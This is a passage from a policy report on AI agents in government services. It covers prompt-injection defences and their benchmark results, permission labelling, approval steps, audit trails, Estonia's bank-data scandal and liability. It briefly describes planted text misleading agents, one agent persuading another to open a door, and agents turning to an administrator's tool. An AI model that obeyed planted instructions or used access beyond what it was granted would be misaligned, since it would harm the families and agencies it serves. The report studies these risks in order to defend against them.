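| SEAgent | AgentDojo for attacks, API-Bank for useful work | 39.14% → 0% | 72.97% → 68.29% |
| AgentSandbox | 97 AgentDojo tasks, with GPT-4o | about 44% → 4.34% | 83.81% → 82.00% |
| ChainCaps | 82 tasks, with five models | 25–68% → 0–4.8% | 100% → 96–100% |

AgentDojo simulates banking, travel, messaging and office work, and API-Bank consists of ordinary tasks that require tools. The percentages cannot be compared across rows because the tasks and models differ.

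SEAgent's perfect score depends on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people checked. On tasks that needed two tools, its rate of useful work fell from 74.39% to 50%, a large drop that its overall average does not show. Chance may explain part of the drop, since SEAgent did better than the unprotected agent on tasks with three or more tools. In another version of the test, the drop on two-tool tasks was only about eight points. Ji and colleagues also assume that an agent exceeds its task only when outside text prompts it to. Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that this assumption is too generous, because agents in them turned to an administrator's tool after a temporary error.

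AgentSandbox kept nearly all of the agent's usefulness. A detector that stopped the agent whenever it suspected an attack let through 6.79% of attacks, but the agent completed only about 37% of ordinary tasks. However, Zhang and colleagues' main test used only one style of attack, on a model from 2024. Several of AgentSandbox's filters are also language models following prompts, so an attacker might exploit the same kind of weakness in them.

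ChainCaps has the most relevant test of combined permissions, because 56 of its 82 tasks were attacks built around them. Most of the remaining failures involved routes the gateway could not fully monitor, such as a script the agent wrote and ran later. A government agent that can only call a department's fixed services would have few such routes.

### One wrong label

These defences work only as well as their labels. In one comparison, ChainCaps blocked every attack and completed all the legitimate work when experts wrote the labels. It blocked 90.9% of attacks when the label writers followed a checklist. With naive labels, it blocked 27.3% of attacks, and half of the legitimate tasks failed.

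Even blocking 90% of attacks may be less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker needs only one badly labelled source, as Karunanithi (2026) points out in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*. If each of M independent labelling decisions has a probability p of being wrong, the chance of at least one opening for an attacker is 1 − (1 − p)^M. When p is 8%, a set of 10 tools that includes three confidential sources has an opening 22% of the time, and a set of 200 tools that includes 60 such sources has one 99% of the time. The labels block 92% of individual attacks in both cases.

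A label author who misunderstands one source tends to misunderstand others, so real mistakes are not independent. When 15 language models each wrote a set of labels for 114 real tools, the labels blocked 89% of attacks on average, but nine of the 15 sets left at least one opening for an attack. In a smaller test, three leading models each labelled the same 19 sensitive sources. They gave too much access in 27 of 57 decisions when they saw only the tools' descriptions, and in none when they also saw the organisation's policy.

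Suppose four departments have five sensitive sources each, and officials get 8% of labeling decisions wrong. If they label all 20 sources separately, the chance that at least one mistake leaves an opening is about 81%. If each department makes a single decision for all its sources, the chance falls to about 28%, but a mistake exposes all five at once. Either way, the departments should test every sensitive source rather than only report the share of attacks they stopped. An opening leads to a breach only if someone finds it and gets an agent to use it.

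### When a person should approve

None of these defences will detect a plausible but false rent, so someone who knows the right figure has to approve the claim before it goes ahead. The parent knows the rent and which school the daughter should attend, so should approve the notice of the move, the benefit claim and the surrender of the old school place. The partner has to approve the use of their own income. But neither adult is likely to know whether an account number belongs to the landlord, so the agency should check that itself. An official should also approve any step that takes money from the family or refuses a claim, partly because of the law on automated decisions.

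A simple question that both adults' mandates already cover, such as whether their income is below the limit, needs no further prompt. This leaves the parent with three approvals for the whole move, which should be few enough to read.

The evidence on whether people read what they approve is discouraging but indirect. Most participants in the Android study ignored permissions, and users of one coding agent approved nearly all of its requests, but neither result shows how many parents would miss a wrong rent figure in a benefit claim. A department could measure this by asking volunteers to review sample claims, some with planted errors, and counting how many errors they catch. Christodorescu and colleagues list the human as a weak link in two of the 11 real attacks they examined, so attackers can exploit the approval step itself.

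If the agent writes the summary that the parent approves, a misled agent may leave out the changed account number. The benefits agency should therefore show the parent the claim it received, with anything unusual at the top.

Approval should also cover only what the parent saw. ChainCaps can make an exception to a label with a signed token that works once, for one request. If the agent altered the claim afterwards, the token would no longer match. SEAgent lets users choose "always allow this pattern", which creates a permanent exception. This may be convenient for office software, but a tired parent could use it to switch off the protection for every later claim.

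### Separating preparation from payment

Under separation of duties, no one party can both prepare a payment and authorise it. Companies have long used this rule against employee fraud, because an employee would need an accomplice to pay themselves. In the benefits agency, one system could prepare the payment to the landlord, and a second, with its own credentials, would have to release it. Someone who stole the first system's credentials or misled its agent could then create a false payment request but could not release the payment.

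Giving the two jobs to two agents is not enough, because one agent may rely on the other's word. Ji and colleagues describe a household in which a web search agent had no permission to open the front door and a separate agent controlled the lock. The search agent, which came from an untrustworthy supplier, asked the lock agent to open the door, and the lock agent complied.

Two copies of the same model may also make the same mistake. If two independent reviewers each miss 5% of altered account numbers, about 0.25% (0.05²) will get past both. If both reviewers are the same model reading the same letter, the figure could stay close to 5%. Ji and colleagues cite research in which planted text also took over the model that was supposed to guard against it.

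The party that releases the payment should therefore not read the letter. It could check the account against the agency's records and the amount against the legal maximum, which conventional software can do. An official would need to review only new accounts and unusual amounts. The same separation should apply to staff, so that an official who can change the agent's settings cannot also approve its payments. A small municipality without enough people for this could share the approval role with a neighbouring one.

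### What the benchmarks leave out

A department might look for a benchmark, a standard set of scored tasks, to predict how an agent would perform. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, reviewed 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks and found none that met all their criteria for public-sector use. The tasks had to be realistic, linked as they would be in a real process, and either occur in the public sector or face similar requirements. The results had to cover cost and fairness between groups of people.

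Only eight of the benchmarks tested whole processes specific to the public sector, and they dealt with courts, climate finance, logistics and security. Of the papers, 20.7% reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness, and only one reported both.

A language model sorted the papers, and the researchers compared its labels with their own for 54 of them. The model agreed poorly with them on whether a benchmark tested a process, but it accepted more benchmarks on this criterion than they did, so this disagreement is unlikely to have excluded a benchmark that met every criterion. It was stricter than they were about relevance to the public sector, so the true number of public-sector benchmarks may be somewhat higher than eight.

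The review left resistance to attack out of its criteria because researchers define robustness in too many different ways. A benchmark that passed the review might therefore not test for attacks like the landlord's letter. The security tests have the opposite gap, since they measure attacks on simulated banking and office work but not how a defence treats different claimants. A filter that flags unusual letters might delay more claims from tenants whose landlords write in a foreign language or by hand. A benefits agency would have to measure that on its own claims before switching the filter on.

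## Can misuse be traced, and who answers for it?

If a benefits agency finds a stranger's account number in the family's claim, it has to work out how the number got there. The agent may have copied it from the landlord's letter, the parent may have typed it, or an official may have changed it later. One principle of the Estonian Information System Authority's Reason Reserve project is that somebody must be able to establish what an agent did and under which authority. The project also requires that actions be traceable to responsible people and organisations.

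An audit trail is a record that lets a reviewer establish who did what, for whom and under which authority. It can show which party entered the wrong number, but the law determines who must correct the claim and compensate the family.

### What an auditor has to establish

For each step of the move, an auditor needs to know the principal, the agent and its version, the chain of delegation, the legal basis, the purpose, the data returned, the action taken and any approvals. The table joins the four departments' records, with fictional dates and reference numbers.

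| | Population register | Tax office | Benefits agency | Municipality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 August 2027, 09:12 | 3 August, 10:07 | 3 August, 10:31 | 4 August, 14:20 |
| Principal | Parent | Parent and partner | Parent | Parent, for the daughter |
| Agent and version | Family's agent, 4.1 | Family's agent, 4.1 | Family's agent, 4.1 | Admissions agent, 2.0 |
| Delegation | Mandate M-118 | M-118 and the partner's mandate, M-119 | M-118 | M-118, passed on by the family's agent |
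| Legal basis | Registration law | Law on income checks for housing benefit | Housing benefit law | School admissions law |
| Purpose | Change of address | Claim HB-2041 | Claim HB-2041 | School transfer |
| Data returned | Current address and household | "Yes", sent to the benefits agency | Receipt for the claim | New place confirmed, 11 August |
| Action taken | Notice of the move filed | None | Claim filed | New place requested; old place given up, 12 August |
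| Approval | Parent signed | Covered by both mandates | Parent signed | Parent approved giving up the old place |

The version matters because an investigator may not be able to reproduce the mistake with a newer model. The legal basis needs its own row because a mandate shows that the parent asked the question but not that the tax office was allowed to answer it.

An auditor would also want to know what the agent had read just before it acted. If the benefits agency keeps a hash of the landlord's letter, the auditor can check that the letter the parent produces later is the one the agent read. The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence, particularly if somebody misled it.

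Each department holds only its own part of the record. An auditor can join the parts using a random reference number created for this move. The parent's personal code would also work, but it would link the move to everything else the state has on record about the parent.

### One short entry at the tax office

Suppose the agent's question reached the tax office through the benefits agency's system, and the tax office logged only "benefits agency, 3 August, 10:07, income check". That entry leaves out the agent, both mandates and the claim number. If the partner later complains that nobody asked for permission, the tax office cannot show that it saw M-119. It has to ask the benefits agency, the subject of the complaint.

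The benefits agency may have kept a better log, but the two logs are hard to match. If the agency's system sent 400 income checks that hour, it sent one every nine seconds on average. If the two departments' clocks were half a minute apart, several checks could match the family's claim. The auditor can be certain of the match only if both departments kept the identifier that each message carried.

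In a full entry on a signed exchange such as X-Road, the signatures and time-stamps prove that the agency's system sent this question at 10:07 and that the tax office answered yes. Neither department can later deny it or change the text unnoticed. But the entry doesn't prove that the question had anything to do with the claim it cites. An official, or a misled agent, could attach "claim HB-2041" to a question about a neighbour, and the exchange would still sign and carry the message.

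Checking whether a query was justified requires comparing it with a record outside the log. Software could check every night that HB-2041 exists, that it was open on 3 August, and that it names the two adults in the query. This would catch an invented purpose, but it would miss an agency that queried data for real cases and purposes without a legal right to it, as happened in Estonia.

### How Estonian agencies came to read bank statements

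Estonia's enforcement register connects public authorities with banks, for example when a bailiff needs to find a debtor's account. An explanatory note in the Riigikogu describes it as only a channel that stores no banking secrets itself. The register replaced an older system, e-arest, on 1 January 2024. Every agency with access to the old systems automatically got access to the new one, according to Baltic News' *Justice chancellor*.

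By the end of February 2025, agencies had used the register to send banks tens of thousands of queries. Ülle Madise, then Chancellor of Justice, investigated concerns that the agencies lacked a proper legal basis for doing this. The Chancellor is an independent official who checks whether the authorities respect the constitution. Madise asked the justice ministry and the centre that runs the register for information and reported her findings in July 2025.

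The most serious finding concerned the Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU), which investigates money laundering. The law let it see basic account information, but it had obtained full statements, which list every transaction. Via Baltica's *Estonia* puts the number of statements at around 2,000. The register had admitted the FIU, so a check of its credentials would have found nothing wrong.

The total number of queries was a poor measure of the intrusion. Maris Lauri, a member of parliament and former justice minister, explained in ERR News' *Reform MP* that an agency that does not know where someone banks asks eight or nine banks, and sends separate queries about the account's existence, number and balance. One person can therefore account for dozens of queries. Lauri said requests for statements were rare, but a single statement reveals far more than all those smaller queries. Anyone who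 monitors an agent by counting its requests could misjudge how intrusive it is in the same way.

The Estonian bank LHV says the FIU unlawfully obtained its clients' statements 1,289 times between January 2020 and July 2025. Baltic News' *LHV demanding damages of €247 million from FIU over banking data access* reports that the bank gave notice that it intended to claim a contractual penalty of €247.5 million, or about €192,000 per statement.

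Justice minister Liisa Pakosta suspended the FIU's access in the summer of 2025. The tax board also lost use of the register for tax fraud investigations. A year later, FIU head Matis Mäeker described the effect in Daily Baltic's *Money Laundering Data Bureau seeks powers back from parliament* (2026). If thieves moved €700,000 from a Finnish association to an Estonian account, he said, the FIU could not tell Finland where the money had gone or whether it was still there.

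The finance ministry had drafted a new law by September 2025, but Madise considered it unconstitutional. A statement reveals someone's habits, beliefs, movements and friends, so she wanted rules as careful as those for surveillance. In ERR News' *Justice chancellor*, she asked for limits on what officials could obtain, how they could use it and how long they could keep it, and for rules on telling the person concerned. She also warned that supervising the register was not enough, because the register does not cover all the circumstances in which officials request or use the data.

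Parliament passed a law in late October 2026. According to Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026), it includes these conditions:

- The FIU may request a statement only as far as a specific proceeding requires, and only if it cannot get the information another way.
- It must log each request and document why the request was necessary and lawful.
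- The Data Protection Inspectorate must regularly review the requests for statements.

Деловые ведомости reported that the law also restores the tax board's right to query accounts directly and automatically. At the end of October it had not taken effect, and the president, now Madise, still had to sign it or send it back to parliament.

Finance minister Jürgen Ligi called the long interruption disproportionate. He has a point about the harm it caused, but the alternative was to let the FIU keep reading statements while parliament decided whether to allow it. The new law requires the FIU to record its reasons, so a reviewer will be able to compare them with the case file.

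It is less clear who answers for the years before. Opposition leader Urmas Reinsalu demanded to know "who is specifically responsible", according to ERR News' *Isamaa chairman*. Ando Kiviberg, who chaired parliament's constitutional committee, asked who had opened the register without valid rules and whether officials were personally responsible. Those questions are hard to answer because access transferred automatically, so no official had to decide again that the FIU should see statements. A department that replaces one version of an agent with another could repeat this problem by copying the old permissions across. It should require a named official to approve them again.

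### What Estonians can see for themselves

Estonia's data tracker shows people which agencies have viewed their information, so they can notice an improper query. It has been on the state portal since 2017, but agencies join voluntarily, and it still covers only 22 databases. Pakosta said it had helped identify several cases of misuse and a cyberattack, Daily Baltic reported. These cases are encouraging, but they don't show how much misuse the tracker missed.

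The government has started to make data access depend on the tracker. Pakosta said that investigative agencies had received access to the enforcement register on condition that people could see queries about their accounts from 1 October 2026. The tax board and the bailiffs connected their systems in time, but the police and the Internal Security Service did not. On 22 October the ministry asked for those two agencies' access to be closed, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register* (2026).

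The head of the Internal Security Service, Margo Palloson, asked for its access to be restored. He argued that the law does not require the service to use the tracker for security work or for vetting people who handle state secrets. He also said that the service had made no queries in criminal proceedings since the deadline and had disabled that function, as Daily Baltic's *Kapo seeks restored access to enforcement register* (2026) reported. Whoever is right about the law, the dispute shows that a government can switch off a powerful agency's access when it misses an audit deadline. An AI agent should also lose access when its logs fail, and in much less than three weeks.

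On 26 November 2026 the cabinet approved a bill that would give the tracker a legal basis and extend it to about 300 databases, including those of the police and the Internal Security Service. Parliament still has to pass it. *When Police Searches Stay Hidden* (Teige, 2026) explains that the bill would let authorities temporarily withhold a record of access if disclosing it could compromise criminal proceedings or national security. Pakosta said that people under surveillance would be notified after the proceedings had ended.

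Some searches have to be hidden from the people they concern, since a suspect who sees a police query may destroy evidence. But these are the searches people have most reason to worry about, so somebody else has to review them. Each hidden entry should also become visible on a set date unless a judge or supervisor extends the delay. Otherwise, an investigation that nobody formally closes could stay hidden indefinitely.

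The tracker needs to record more detail about agents' queries. The partner cannot tell from an entry that reads "benefits agency, income check" whether an official or an agent looked, or for which claim. An entry such as "the family's agent checked whether your joint income was below the housing benefit limit, under your mandate of 1 August" would let the partner recognise a proper query or object to an improper one.

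### Other ways to audit

In the rest of the European Union, people can usually get similar information only by asking for it. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice held that people may learn when and why somebody consulted their data, but not normally which employee did so, because employees have rights too. Software has no privacy to protect, so a department would have little reason to withhold an agent's name and version.

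The US Privacy Act requires agencies to keep an account of the records they disclose, including the date, nature and purpose of the disclosure and the recipient's name and address. They must keep it for at least five years and show it to the person concerned on request, except for certain disclosures to law enforcement. The account does not have to include access under the "need to know" exception, so an agent that read thousands of files inside one benefits agency might leave no entry in it.

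Inspectors general can demand an American agency's records, and they report to Congress as well as to the head of the agency, but the president can remove them. President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice, but did not reinstate them. Estonia's National Audit Office is now doing a comparable job, with an audit that is a thorough way to find bad practices but slow to stop them. It is examining the FIU's queries to state databases, including whether anyone can check them afterwards, and expects to report in the third quarter of 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *National Audit Office begins audit of FIU data requests* (2026).

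A data protection authority can check a sample more often. If 1% of queries are improper, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only one in 1,000 is improper, the chance falls to 26%, and the reviewer still has to recognise the improper query. The authority would do better to start with queries that match no open case, concern a protected address, or involve a relative of the official who made them. The FIU's statements may be few enough to review one by one.

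All these reviewers depend on the log being intact. A tamper-evident log gives each entry a hash computed from the entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If an official deletes the tax office's log entry for 10:07, every later hash stops matching. The official could recompute them all, so the tax office should send the latest hash to an outside body, say every hour. To hide the deletion, the official would then have to change the outside body's copy too. This protects entries once the system has written them, but it doesn't catch queries the system never logged or false purposes entered at the time.

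### Keeping the trail from becoming a new pool

The joined table contains the family's new address, their benefit claim and the daughter's school, which is much of what a pooled database would reveal about them. A careless government could keep its departments' records separate and still recreate such a database in its audit office.

The simplest protection is to leave the columns where they are, let an auditor join them only for a recorded reason, and log the auditor's access too. Departments can also store less data. The tax office could keep a hash of its answer instead of the answer itself, which would still let an auditor confirm a disputed reply. If the only possible replies are "yes" and "no", though, anyone could hash both and see which one matched, so the tax office would have to add a long random number to the answer before hashing it and store that number somewhere else.

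Deciding how long to keep the logs is harder. LHV's complaint went back more than five years, and an agency that had deleted its logs after one year could not have answered it. But old logs reveal where somebody lived and which services they used. A department could keep the full entry until the deadline for appeals has passed, then reduce it to the date, the agent, the legal basis and the hash.

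Showing people who has looked up their records can also put them at risk. A violent partner who controls the household's phone could open the tracker and see that a victim support service had looked up their partner's record. The tracker therefore needs a way to hide entries to protect the person as well as the state.

### When software makes the decision

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as refusing housing benefit clearly does. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and laws that authorise the decision and protect the person's rights. A benefits agency would normally need such a law, since it can rarely rely on a claimant's consent.

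The rule still applies to an agency if an official merely clicks "approve". European regulators' guidance requires the official to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider the relevant data. An official who signs off 300 claims in a 7.5-hour day has 90 seconds for each, which may be enough for a plain approval but is hardly enough for a refusal.

The Court of Justice has widened the article to cover some software that only advises. In a 2023 case, a lender had refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the borrower could not have got an explanation from either of them, because the lender did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would not have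 counted as having made a decision.

Departments that use one another's software could leave a family in the same position. If a central office scored claims for fraud risk and the benefits agency refused those with high scores, the central office would probably be making automated decisions. It is less certain that the tax office makes one when it answers the threshold question about income, because it compares a recorded figure with a legal limit, whereas SCHUFA's score predicted how somebody would behave. Still, if a "no" from the tax office always leads to a refusal, a careful government would treat the two steps together as one automated decision.

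A 2025 ruling explains what the person can then demand. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a formula would not be enough. It suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might suffice. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides what the person gets.

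For a simple refusal, the agency could write, "Your joint income was €400 above the limit." A decision is harder to explain when an agent chose its own steps, because the agency has to know which records the agent consulted and how each one affected the outcome. The agency can reconstruct this from a good audit trail, but probably not from anything else.

National law can be stricter. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the authority has no discretion or room for judgement. Software could apply a fixed fee under this rule, but it could not choose between two children with equally strong claims to the last school place. A separate rule for German social benefits allows automation unless something in the case calls for an official to handle it.

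Both German laws also require the authority to consider relevant facts that a person reports and that the automatic procedure would not find. If the parent writes that they have since lost their job, the agency cannot ignore the letter and rely on the tax office's "no".

### When the error came from another department

Suppose an employer reported the partner's income as €19,900 instead of €9,900. The tax office recorded that figure and answered that the couple's income was over €34,000, so the benefits agency refused their claim for housing benefit. The municipality then refused the daughter free school meals, which it gives to children in families on housing benefit. The family has lost two benefits, though every department can show that it followed its own rules.

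The family first needs a correction. The GDPR lets people have inaccurate data corrected, and the body that corrects it must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The US Privacy Act has a similar duty, which relies on the agency's record of disclosures. Here the tax office has to tell the benefits agency, which needs its own audit trail to find the refusal and warn the municipality. The rule covers data more clearly than conclusions drawn from it, so a government should state that correcting an income figure also reopens every decision based on the old one.

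Compensation is more difficult. The GDPR places most duties on the "controller", the body that decides why and how personal data is processed. People can claim for harm caused by a breach of the regulation, and a controller avoids liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible. If several controllers are responsible for the same processing, each is liable for the whole loss, and one that pays can recover the others' shares from them. The family would not have to work out how much each department owed.

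However, these rules help only if somebody broke the regulation. The regulation requires taking every reasonable step to keep data accurate, and a tax office that faithfully copied an employer's figure may have done that. German state liability law has a similar gap, because it generally requires an official to have breached a duty at least negligently. The family might recover the benefits on appeal but get nothing for a late rent payment or the flat they lost because of it.

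A department cannot always blame its source. In a Belgian case, a notary mistakenly left a man's bank account number in a company document, and the official gazette published it, as the law required. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the body in charge of the gazette was responsible for its own processing, even though it had not written the text, unless national law made others jointly responsible. Robodebt went more badly wrong even though the figures from the other office were correct, and the department that misused them was plainly at fault.

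The fairest arrangement would make the department that made the decision answer to the family first. The benefits agency would correct the refusal, pay what it owed and cover direct losses such as late fees. It could then recover the money from the tax office or the employer if either had been careless. The agency might respond by rechecking every figure it received, which would undo the benefit of sharing data. The right to recover the money should limit that, as would a rule that the agency only has to check figures that the family disputes or that look plainly wrong.

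A commercial agent adds another party, its provider. If the parent's assistant misread the rent, the benefits agency has done nothing wrong, and the parent may have signed the claim. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a lost benefit alone. The parent would have to rely on the contract with the provider, and consumer contracts often limit what the provider pays. A government that licenses agents could require providers to accept liability for such mistakes and to carry insurance.

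### Who watches the agent between audits

Most public bodies are not set up to monitor an agent day by day. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) draws on interviews with six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. Separate units handled data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and could veto a project. Teams consulted these units at particular moments, such as when a project started or began using a new kind of data. Oversight generally ended once a unit gave its approval.

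Review by separate units works for a web form that stays the same for years. But an agent may meet a new situation in every claim, so it would produce far more events than those units could review. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that much of the oversight has to move to the departments whose work the agent does, with some central control. Officials already struggle to decide who is responsible for projects that span several departments, and the researchers expect agents to make this problem worse.

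Moving oversight to caseworkers has its own problems. The interviewees described colleagues with heavy workloads and few digital skills who saw new oversight duties as a burden. To avoid conflict, some project teams had also narrowed their plans before showing them to the compliance units. A department under the same pressure might leave awkward cases, such as the family with the sublet flat, out of an agent's trial.

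Schmitz and colleagues recommend separate displays for technical teams and for the officials who know the subject. In the benefit claim, a technician might need to see that version 4.1 fails more often than version 4.0, while a caseworker needs to see that the rent is €900 in the claim but €600 in the letter. The researchers also warn against assuming that software can observe a whole process, because old systems and manual steps remain. If the new school confirms the place by telephone, the municipality should log the call, who took it and when, so that an auditor does not find an unexplained gap just before the old place is cancelled.

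Six interviews cannot show how common these problems are. The officials came from a course on AI in the public sector that Schmitz coordinated, so they probably knew more about AI than most of their colleagues. But the family's move also lacks an owner, since it involves four departments and none is responsible for all of it. Each department could name an official who answers for the agent's actions in its column of the table and can stop the agent there. A central office would then need the authority to connect the agent's actions across departments when something goes wrong, and to tell the family which department will put it right.
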